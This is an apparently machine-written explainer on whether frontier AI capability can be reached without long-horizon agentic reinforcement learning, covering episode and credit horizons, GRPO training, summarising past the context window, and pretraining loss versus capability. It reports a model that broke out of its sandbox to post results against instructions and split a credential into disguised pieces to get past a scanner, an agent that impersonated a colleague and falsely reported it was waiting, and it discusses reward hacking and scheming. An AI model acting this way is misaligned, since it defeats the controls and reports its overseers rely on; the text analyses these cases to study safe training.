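# Whether frontier AI capability can be reached without long-horizon agentic reinforcement learning

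## What is long-horizon reinforcement learning, and why would anyone want to do without it?

Long-horizon agentic reinforcement learning trains AI language models on long tasks. The model attempts a task over many steps, using software tools, and the training process scores the attempt mainly by its final result. Since 2024, developers of the strongest models have used reinforcement learning first on long chains of written reasoning and then on tasks of this kind. Some people who work on AI safety would rather limit training to short tasks that a person or a program can check. Whether a developer could do that and still have a frontier model (one of the most capable anywhere) depends on what the restriction forbids and what the model has to be able to do.

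Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of data. The resulting base model continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, and a program, a person or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The score is called the reward, and one complete attempt, from the start of the task to the point of scoring, is called an episode.

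*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the typical episode of 2022 and 2023 at a single reply of about 500 tokens. An agent's episode is longer because the agent acts before it answers. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools and passes back their output. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training such agents, describes this process formally. At each turn, the model writes some thinking, takes an action, such as a web search or terminal command, and receives the tool's output, called an observation. The original request and everything that has happened so far make up the state, which the model uses to take its next turn. After the last turn, the model gives a final answer, and the whole sequence, which may be fifty turns long, earns a single reward of either 1 or 0.

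### Three things called "horizon"

The word "horizon" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a restriction on one of them can leave the others untouched.

Episode length is how long an attempt runs, counted in tokens, tool calls or hours. These measures can differ widely for the same run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to get a file location from a colleague, copy the files and start a server. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes but changed only two things in the outside world. Length is also a poor measure of what the task required, since repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. Developers don't fix the length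 in advance either. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a reply ends when the model emits an end-of-text marker, so the model partly learns the length. Developers who want shorter episodes impose a cut-off or subtract reward for overruns.

The credit horizon is how many steps back a reward can influence what the model learns. In the standard formulation, training pushes each action towards a higher total of present and future rewards:

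r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, a reward at the end of the episode counts in full for the first action. When γ is 0, only an action's immediate reward counts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this myopic optimisation.

*Kevin* (2025), an experiment in writing fast code for graphics chips, shows that a developer can vary the credit horizon without changing the episode. The model writes a program, sees how it did, and revises it over several turns, with a score for each version. The researchers considered giving each turn only its own score, but this failed to reward a poor early version that led to a good later one. They also considered giving every turn the episode's best score, but this ignored what each turn had contributed. A discounted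 sum with γ at 0.4 scaled best over eight turns, and under it a score three turns later counted for about 6% of its value. Many systems use no such discount. Zhang explains that GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, spreads the final result equally over every token in the episode, so a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

Task horizon has to do with people: it is how long the task would take a skilled person. The usual measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals on a range of tasks and ran models on the same ones, about eight times each. The shortest took a person a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). One of nine minutes was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a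 molecular simulation, and one of eight hours was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies. For each model they then fitted the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the typical human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The fit supplies β, the steepness of the curve, and h. When t equals h the model succeeds half the time, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". For OpenAI's o3, in spring 2025, it was about 110 minutes. In the abilities that matter for AI research, public models have since improved rapidly and become harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

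METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as a measure of difficulty. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

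In practice, a task can be long by one of the three horizons and short by another. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that one version of the Chinese open model used an average of 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME, an American contest that gives high-school students about twelve minutes a problem, and 45,000 on a set of olympiad problems. By Zhang's figures, agents in simulated households and web shops need only 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for an episode of 5 to 20 turns. A cap of 30,000 tokens would leave room for the shopping episodes but cut off much of the olympiad work, which involves no tools or contact with the outside world. Wang and colleagues mention runs of a simulated vending business that exceed 20 million tokens but consist of simple decisions. The credit horizon can also be short when the run is long, since a developer could let an agent run for a day and still reward each step only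 for itself.

### Five degrees of restriction

What a developer gives up depends on which of these horizons it caps and how tightly. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to fix faults such as an online shop sometimes charging a customer twice for the same order.

The strictest rule would allow only single answers. The model receives the complaint and the file that contains the bug, then writes the corrected code without working through the problem first. Automatic tests check the code, and the reward depends on the results. An episode like this might last a few hundred tokens.

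Under a looser rule, the developer permits bounded chains of thought. The model gets the same material but may write out its reasoning before it answers, up to a limit of, say, 30,000 tokens. It can trace what happens when a customer presses the button twice, suspect the code that retries failed payments, and discard its first idea for a repair. But it cannot try anything out, so nothing in the episode will correct a wrong guess about the payment system.

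Bounded tool-using episodes remove that handicap. The model has the shop's whole code base, a terminal, and perhaps twenty tool calls or half an hour. It searches for the payment code, writes a test that reproduces the double charge, makes a change and runs the test again. The episode stops at the limit, and the reward depends on the state of the code at that point. Twenty calls is a tight limit, given that Zhang gives a range of 20 to more than 100 turns for SWE-bench, a standard collection of real software bugs. Some developers already use time limits for reasons unrelated to safety. The tasks in *KLong* (2026) can take over 12 hours, too long for training on complete attempts, so its training process cuts episodes off at a limit and raises the limit in stages. If a limit keeps rising, it eventually places little restriction on episode length.

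A developer could instead allow long episodes with a short credit horizon. The agent may then spend all day working on the double charges. It reads payment logs, adds code to record what happens at checkout, waits for the fault to recur and tries a repair. After each step, a human or machine overseer judges whether the step was sensible, and that judgement is used to reward only that step. The reward never depends on whether the double charges stopped. Farquhar and colleagues propose roughly this scheme, in which the overseer may estimate how useful a step will be but may not wait to see its results.

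In full long-horizon agentic RL, without restrictions, the agent works through the same long day and is also trained on the outcome. If the double charges stop and nothing else breaks, every action in the episode gets some of the credit, including an early hunch that the fault was in the shop's own code rather than at the bank.

Ranking these rules from strictest to loosest is a slight simplification. The bounded tool-using episode is short, but training can assign credit across all its steps, whereas the day-long episode with step-by-step scoring is long but limits credit to individual steps. Somebody who worries that nobody can review a long run will prefer the first, and somebody who worries about models learning to scheme across many steps may prefer the second. A developer can also impose both limits. All of these rules apply only to reinforcement learning. They don't restrict pretraining,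 whose data may include records of long projects, or stop anyone from running a model for a week after training it on half-hour episodes.

### Two meanings of "frontier capability"

A claim that restricted training can or cannot reach the frontier is hard to assess without knowing which capability it refers to. One is solving hard, well-specified, short problems, such as an olympiad question, a self-contained algorithm, or the double charge once somebody has found the right file. The other is finishing long delegated projects, such as building a working payment system for the shop's owner without supervision.

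A model that can solve hard problems may still fail to finish long tasks. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe models that can solve problems which would have been research contributions a few years ago, but that lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done when a task takes several hours. They also warn that the ability to finish long tasks depends partly on the scaffold, since the same model completes longer tasks inside better software. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems, and those problems make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

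METR's time horizon falls between the two targets. Its tasks can be long, but unlike most jobs, they are self-contained and a program can score most of them. When Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness" (e.g. a changing environment or limited resources), models did worse on the messier ones even at equal length, although they were improving on both kinds at similar rates. Kwa and colleagues also found that time horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. METR (2026) cautions that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. So a developer might hit the first target under a tight cap on episodes and still miss the second by a wide margin.

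### The appeal of restriction, and the main doubt

The simplest argument for short tasks is that people can say what they want and check whether they got it. A reviewer can read a twenty-line patch, but much more can go wrong in a day of an agent's work. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent with a longer horizon can use early steps to tamper with later checks.

A second argument concerns the goals a model might learn from long episodes. The philosopher Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might feign good behaviour during training in order to gain power. If an episode lasts a month, training directly penalises a model that ignores consequences a month away. It does not directly reward concern for what happens later, and a model that gave up reward now for the sake of the distant future would normally earn less. Carlsmith still thinks long episodes make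 goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, mostly because the model gets used to reasoning about remote consequences, a habit that could serve a longer-range goal if one arose. He says this view is partly a hazy intuition.

The other practice is to use short episodes to instil long-term aims. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can hardly wait a year for every reward, but it can reward the model today for behaviour that an evaluator expects to be profitable. The model can then learn to look further ahead than the episode lasts, so short episodes don't guarantee short-term goals. The evaluator's forecast is also a less precise signal than the real result, and it may not distinguish a model that aims at honest profit from one that will do considerable harm along the way. The scheme in which an overseer scores each step for its future usefulness seems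 close to this second practice. Farquhar and colleagues say only that the scheme removes the incentive to plan multi-step cheating, not that no model will do it.

The main doubt about the programme is that the danger may lie in the capability itself, however a model acquired it. A model that can complete a six-month project could also complete a harmful one, whether for a malicious user or for some aim it picked up elsewhere in training. On this view, a training restriction makes a model safer only to the extent that it makes it less capable, so a developer who recovered the lost capability would also lose the safety benefit. Carlsmith, by contrast, argues that a system trained only for short-term approval could help with long projects more safely than one with long-term goals of its own, provided that people can recognise a good next step. But he accepts that someone could fairly easily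 turn a powerful system of this sort into a dangerous long-term optimiser. He also takes seriously the worry that it would not be competitive with systems trained directly on long horizons, and he thinks people may well train those anyway.

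## How are frontier models trained now, and how long are the episodes?

Developers now train frontier models close to the unrestricted end of that range, on long tool-using episodes rewarded for the final result. The method grew out of work on much shorter episodes, and the change took about two years.

### From single problems to agents

Before 2024, reinforcement learning on language models mostly meant training on human preferences. People compared replies, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. This made models much more useful. In the talk *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor (2026) give the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT. Human judges preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Each episode was a single reply, and no program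 checked whether it was right.

In 2023 Ross Taylor, then at Meta, tried something closer to the current method. His team gave the Llama 2 base model extra pretraining on mathematics and science, then ran RL on problems whose answers a program could verify. The resulting model beat GPT-4 on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, though the team never published the work. The model didn't improve when it wrote more before answering, and it didn't revisit its own mistakes. It also had only about 4,000 tokens to work in.

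OpenAI trained o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek trained R1 (January 2025) on single problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and code, and let the models write a long chain of thought before answering. The average response of R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, grew steadily longer over thousands of training steps. Taylor says this shocked him, because his team had tried essentially the same recipe. He attributes the result to a better base model, a larger context and more computing power for RL. This is his judgement in hindsight, and no experiment separates the effects of the three.

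In the episodes used to train those earlier models, the model acted only once, by answering, however long it reasoned. During 2025, developers extended the method to tasks in which a model acts many times. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how the company generated artificial agent tasks on a large scale, then used RL in which the model interacts with real and synthetic environments. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built a training system that works with almost any scaffold, and the company's *Forge* credits that system for the abilities of its M2.5 model. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), each training task comes with a working computer environment, and the reward depends on what the agent produces there.

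Most published work concerns code, which automatic tests can score. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) applies the same approach to finance, law, consulting and operations. Automatic tests can't determine whether an investor memo is good, so the company shapes a separate reward for each task.

### One round of training

A training task has three parts: an environment, an instruction and a checker. For the online shop that sometimes charges customers twice, the environment would be a sandbox (an isolated computer) holding the shop's code and a terminal. The instruction would be to stop the double charges, and the checker would be a set of tests the agent cannot see. Developers don't use every task they collect. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Cognition tests each one automatically, removes those that would teach the model little,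 and hardens tasks against reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the job.

The model then attempts the task several times, say eight, each time in a fresh copy of the sandbox. The attempts diverge because the model's output is partly random. One starts with the payment logs, another with the checkout page. In each attempt, the model thinks, uses tools and reads the results over many turns, until it gives a final answer or hits a limit. The checker runs its tests and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0.

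Next, the training process compares the attempts with each other. Under GRPO, the widely used algorithm mentioned earlier, each attempt receives a score called its advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The group mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantage of a successful attempt is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and that of a failed one is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success on a hard task has a stronger effect than a common one. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, no attempt differs from the mean and the group provides no training signal, which is one reason to remove tasks that are far too easy or too hard.

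Finally, training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of a successful attempt more likely and each token of a failed attempt less likely, in proportion to the advantage. This applies only to tokens the model generated. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how tool output stays in the record as context, but the model is not trained to produce it. The standard method can also include a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy of the model. The updated model then attempts new tasks, and the cycle repeats.

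GRPO spreads the result equally over every token, so wasted work in a successful attempt gets full credit. If a successful attempt ran to 60,000 tokens and the model spent 15,000 of them on a mistaken theory about the customer's bank, each of those 15,000 tokens would get +1.73, the same as each token in the line that fixed the fault. Training can still work because it averages over many attempts. The mistaken theory should appear more often in failures than in successes, so on balance training discourages it.

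The averaging gets harder as episodes get longer because, as Taylor and Taylor explain, random variation in the updates grows with the length of the attempt, and rare rewards make this worse. One response is to reward important steps directly. *AREX* (2026), a paper on research agents, gives a bonus to steps that annotators have labelled as decisive, while keeping the correctness of the final answer as the main objective. Another response is to train a second model, called a critic or value model, to estimate partway through an attempt how well it will end. This provides a signal before the episode finishes and removes the need for a group of attempts at the same task, but the developer has two models to tune and update.

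Training can also stall over a long series of updates. Pan and colleagues trace one cause to failed attempts in which the model picked a very unlikely token. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and the model picks the last, training on the failed attempt lowers that token's underlying score. It also raises the other two scores by amounts in the ratio 0.70 to 0.29, which widens the most likely token's lead. After enough of these updates the model stops exploring, and its rewards can level off within a few hundred steps. Cognition reduced the problem by preventing the model from picking the least likely tokens during attempts.

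### Training past the context window

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that reads many files and runs many tests may fill the window long before it finishes. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, explains how Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its Composer model to continue beyond that point.

When the text reaches a set length, the training process inserts a request for a summary. The model thinks, then summarizes its work so far. It continues from that summary, along with its plan, the remaining tasks and the number of summaries so far. On a hard problem, this can happen several times in one episode. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote during the episode, including the summaries. If a summary omits a vital detail and this causes the attempt to fail, training makes that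 kind of summary less likely, even if the failure came 50,000 tokens later.

Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully tuned set of summarising instructions that was thousands of tokens long. Those instructions produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's averaged about 1,000, and they halved the loss of accuracy due to summarising. In one test, an early version of the model got the video game Doom running on a simulated processor after 170 turns, summarising more than 100,000 tokens of work in about 1,000. One of its summaries recorded what it had built, which errors it had fixed, and that the image file it was supposed to produce had never appeared.

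A developer who wants to restrict horizons therefore can't rely on a small context window to keep episodes short. In Composer's tests, the model was set to summarize every 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, but the episode and the credit horizon both spanned the whole chain of windows. The developer would have to apply the cap to all the windows combined or score each window separately, but with separate scoring, nothing would reward the model for leaving good notes for the next window.

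Failed summaries can also make episodes longer. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a terminal, describes a run in which mismatched settings caused 98.3% of full summaries to fail. The agent kept only a short fragment of its history and began repeating work. Average episode length rose from 22 turns to 30, and more attempts ran out of time. A developer who saw only the turn counts might have thought the agent was learning to persevere.

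The other approach is to enlarge the context window. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, with agentic RL at a scale of a million tokens, using a system that preserves the state of each attempt and its sandbox.

### What more of this training has achieved

Cognition's SWE-1.7, released in July 2026, offers some evidence of what long-task RL can still add. The company began with a version of Kimi K2.7 that had already been through a lot of RL, then trained it further on software engineering, with an emphasis on longer tasks that an agent does while its user is busy elsewhere. Like Composer, the model learned to summarise its own work and carry on. Pan and colleagues compare it with Kimi K2.7 Code, Moonshot's own coding model, and with two closed models:

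| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% | 43.0% | 46.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 84.4% |

These gains are large for a model that had already received so much of this training. On Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks in a terminal, the failure rate fell by about a third. On FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, the model went from 13 points behind GPT-5.5 to less than one point behind. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that such training does not soon reach a ceiling, which seems right, at least for coding.

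It is much harder to say how much of the gain came from episode length. Cognition improved its infrastructure, training stability, data and methods for long tasks all at once. It doesn't report a comparison run with the same tasks and computing power but shorter episodes, so better tasks may account for most of the improvement. Pan and colleagues also describe the starting model as "a Kimi K2.7 base", which may not be the same model as the Kimi K2.7 Code in the table. Finally, Cognition trains only for software engineering, so gains on software engineering benchmarks are to be expected.

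Paper Instruments found a smaller gain in office work when it applied more RL to GLM-5.3 Flash, an open Chinese model. Scores on six benchmarks rose by 4.1 points on average, while the model generated 6.5% fewer tokens. This comparison doesn't isolate episode length either, but it shows that agentic RL can improve a model without making it generate more tokens. Neither company set out to measure how much RL adds to a base model of fixed quality.

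### How long the episodes are

Published figures for the length of training episodes mostly count turns or tokens. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that attempts at long software tasks take "tens or hundreds of turns". Cassano and Rush describe tasks that need hundreds of actions. Research papers tend to report shorter episodes. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents to do research using both text and images, with a context of 128,000 tokens and at least 75 turns of tool use, which the paper describes as substantially longer than earlier similar work. Kimi K3's million tokens are about eight times the 128,000 in *Long-MDR*.

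MiniMax has disclosed more than most developers about the scale of its training. Its M4 model, released in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes a system that runs RL on a model of about that size, with a million-token context window, on a cluster of 10,000 AI chips. M4's RL used a fifth as much compute as its pretraining. MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 fields and then merged them. It also mentions "ultra-long-horizon tasks" and on the order of a million sandboxes, but gives no typical or maximum episode length.

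In M4's best-known run, the model started with an empty folder and worked for 24 hours to build a web browser, according to 凤凰网's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026), a Chinese news report on MiniMax. M4 made over 4,000 tool calls and wrote some 120,000 lines of code. This run took place after training, and the model may never have trained on an episode anything like a day long. Whether a model can learn such persistence from shorter episodes is one of the main questions for horizon-restricted training.

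OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) also does not disclose the length of training episodes. It concerns an internal model, trained for long-running tasks, that had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI says the actions of such models may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", but this refers to how long the models work in use.

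OpenAI does describe how the model behaved when it worked for a long time. In one internal test, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the office messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results. In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces, put them back together when the program ran, and said openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

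OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence does not. This supports the concern that long runs are hard to oversee. But OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them well behaved for longer. OpenAI doesn't say whether that training needed long episodes, but it seems likely. If it did, a strict cap on episode length would also rule out one remedy for bad behaviour on long tasks.

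The most direct public remark on episode length comes from Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, he argued that training is unlikely to make models deceptive by accident. He said developers do not run RL over year-long episodes, and "for now, we're running it over a week at most". He therefore expected models to learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop the ambitious long-range goals that would lead them to seek power.

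Shah gave an upper limit, so a typical episode could be far shorter. It is also unclear whether "we" meant his own company or the field. His remark does not conflict with OpenAI's mention of weeks, because he was talking about training and OpenAI was talking about use. OpenAI may have trained on episodes longer than a week, but its account does not show that it did.

At 100 tokens per second, a speed MiniMax quotes for M4, a model writing continuously for a week would produce about 60 million tokens, enough to fill M4's context window sixty times. A week-long episode would therefore need many rounds of summarising, unless the agent spent most of the week waiting for something like an experiment to finish. For example, an agent that starts a five-day computation, waits and then reads the result could have a week-long episode of only a few thousand tokens.

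The largest gap in the public record is the distribution of episode lengths at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An average would not be enough, because a few long episodes can account for most of the tokens. If 99 of every 100 episodes run to 50,000 tokens and the other runs to 10 million, the typical episode is short, but the long one accounts for about two-thirds of all tokens. A developer who removed the long episodes would keep nearly all the training tasks but lose most of the training tokens. The effect on the finished model could be slight or severe, depending on what the model learns from them. Outsiders also don't know how far back these companies assign credit in their longest episodes, or whether they score intermediate work.

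## How much capability comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning?

A cap on episode length or credit horizon doesn't affect pretraining, so a restricted developer would keep whatever capability comes from that stage. Outsiders had little data on how much capability that is until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining losses within two weeks of each other. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with examples of models that have almost the same loss but very different abilities.

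### How developers measure pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, a probability of 10% gives 2.30, and certainty gives 0. The tester does this for every token in the test text and averages the results:

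loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually occurred, p₂ the same for the second, and so on. This average is also called log-perplexity. Raising e to its power gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's figures, converts GPT-3.5's loss of 0.986 to a perplexity of about 2.7, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 to about 2.1. The difference compounds with each token, so for 100 tokens of typical code, the newer model gives the correct sequence a probability about six billion times higher.

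OpenAI takes its test text from its own code and keeps that part out of training. It was already doing something similar for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI trained smaller models, some with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the computing power, L the resulting loss, and c the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. Few other measures of a language model are as predictable.

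Loss is useful for judging what later training adds because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it is a property of the raw pretrained model and doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Letting the model reason before it answers doesn't lower the loss either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). So if two models have the same loss and one does far better on tests, pretraining probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Equal loss doesn't prove that the base models are identical, since one could be better at algebra and the other at remembering the names of software libraries. But OpenAI's chart gives a single value for GPT-4o and o1, and another for GPT-4.1 and o3, which suggests that each pair shares a base or something close to it.

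### Pachocki's case for pretraining

From a distance, a modern AI system looks like a collection of techniques, each aimed at a particular ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that these techniques are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a simpler process, which is training a predictor on a very large body of data. In his account, developers build a large computer, pretrain a model on it, and then use RL and other methods to draw out what the model can already do in principle. These are some of the losses he published:

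| Date | Model | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 |

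Part of his argument is that an ordinary test can compare models only within a limited range of ability. GPT-2 would score too badly on today's tests for the result to mean much, and by the time of GPT-4, models were close to full marks on the tests of GPT-2's day. All of these models can still be compared by their loss. He also reports that OpenAI's internal evaluation on unsolved mathematical problems began to produce a series of breakthroughs once it used a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he can't say what they will be.

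The mathematics is impressive but is weak evidence about the source of the ability. The model at 0.76 had presumably also received a great deal of RL, perhaps more than any model before it. Better evidence for pretraining would be an older base model that failed after the same RL. "Harnessing" is also compatible with a large role for later training. In Raschka's version of the idea, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply what it knows. A developer with an excellent base model but poor later training might then have a model with plenty of knowledge that it couldn't access.

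In OpenAI's data, loss has fallen much faster in 2026 than it did before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitting two straight lines to the 13 released models and leaving out the internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. Pachocki attributes most of this to long-running research and investment in computing power, with a smaller contribution from AI systems that help with the research.

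In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects OpenAI catching up and is a poor guide to the distant future. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the fall averaged about 0.04 a year, not quite twice the slower rate.

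The flat stretch before 2026 is better evidence about later training than the steep one. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, loss fell by only 0.025, while OpenAI's models went from chatting to writing substantial software. The blogger thezvi (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was just a larger model.

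### Kaplan's reply

In his reply, Kaplan measured what finished models can do using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score devised by the research group Epoch AI. The page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. A good result on a hard test therefore counts for more than the same result on an easy one. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. For scale, the best score on Epoch AI's own index rises by about 16.6 points a year, a figure Ivanov quotes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*.

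Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the scores Kaplan gave for four OpenAI models, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets them beside the losses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which is more than a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate. Their losses differ by only 0.002, so o3's base model would assign 100 tokens of typical code a probability about 1.2 times higher than GPT-4o's would. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than either but scored 12 points below o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

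Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140. The larger gain came with 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. Anthropic's losses aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's because each company tests on its own data, but each comparison here is within one company.

These figures refute the idea that pretraining loss alone determines capability, but they don't show what percentage comes from each stage. GPT-4o has the weaker base and no reasoning training, o3 has almost the same base with reasoning training, and GPT-4.5 has the better base without reasoning training. Relative to GPT-4o, reasoning training and the rest of o3's later training added 22 points, and the better base added 10. The comparison lacks a model with GPT-4.5's base and o3's later training. If the two effects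 simply add up, that model would score 159. If a better base learns more from the same RL, which seems plausible, it would score higher, and there would be no single correct way to divide the points above 159 between the stages.

Part of the 22 points may also come from how long the models work on an answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that, within a few months of each other, developers began using more RL, models began to write out their reasoning, and models began spending more computing power on each answer. A reasoning model that had to answer immediately would lose some of its advantage. But the extra writing helps only if the model can use it, and Ross Taylor's 2023 model, trained by RL on a weaker base, did no better when it wrote more. Subtracting the benefit of longer answers therefore would not isolate the contribution of RL.

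OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, yet two broad capability indices, including Epoch AI's, showed no matching change. METR's researchers suggest that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Even so, the mismatch casts some doubt on the expectation that capability closely follows loss.

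### Other evidence from the timing

The wider record of progress also suggests that later training matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers adopted reasoning models and put more effort into RL. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. On this reading, large-scale reasoning RL gave both companies the same one-off acceleration at different times.

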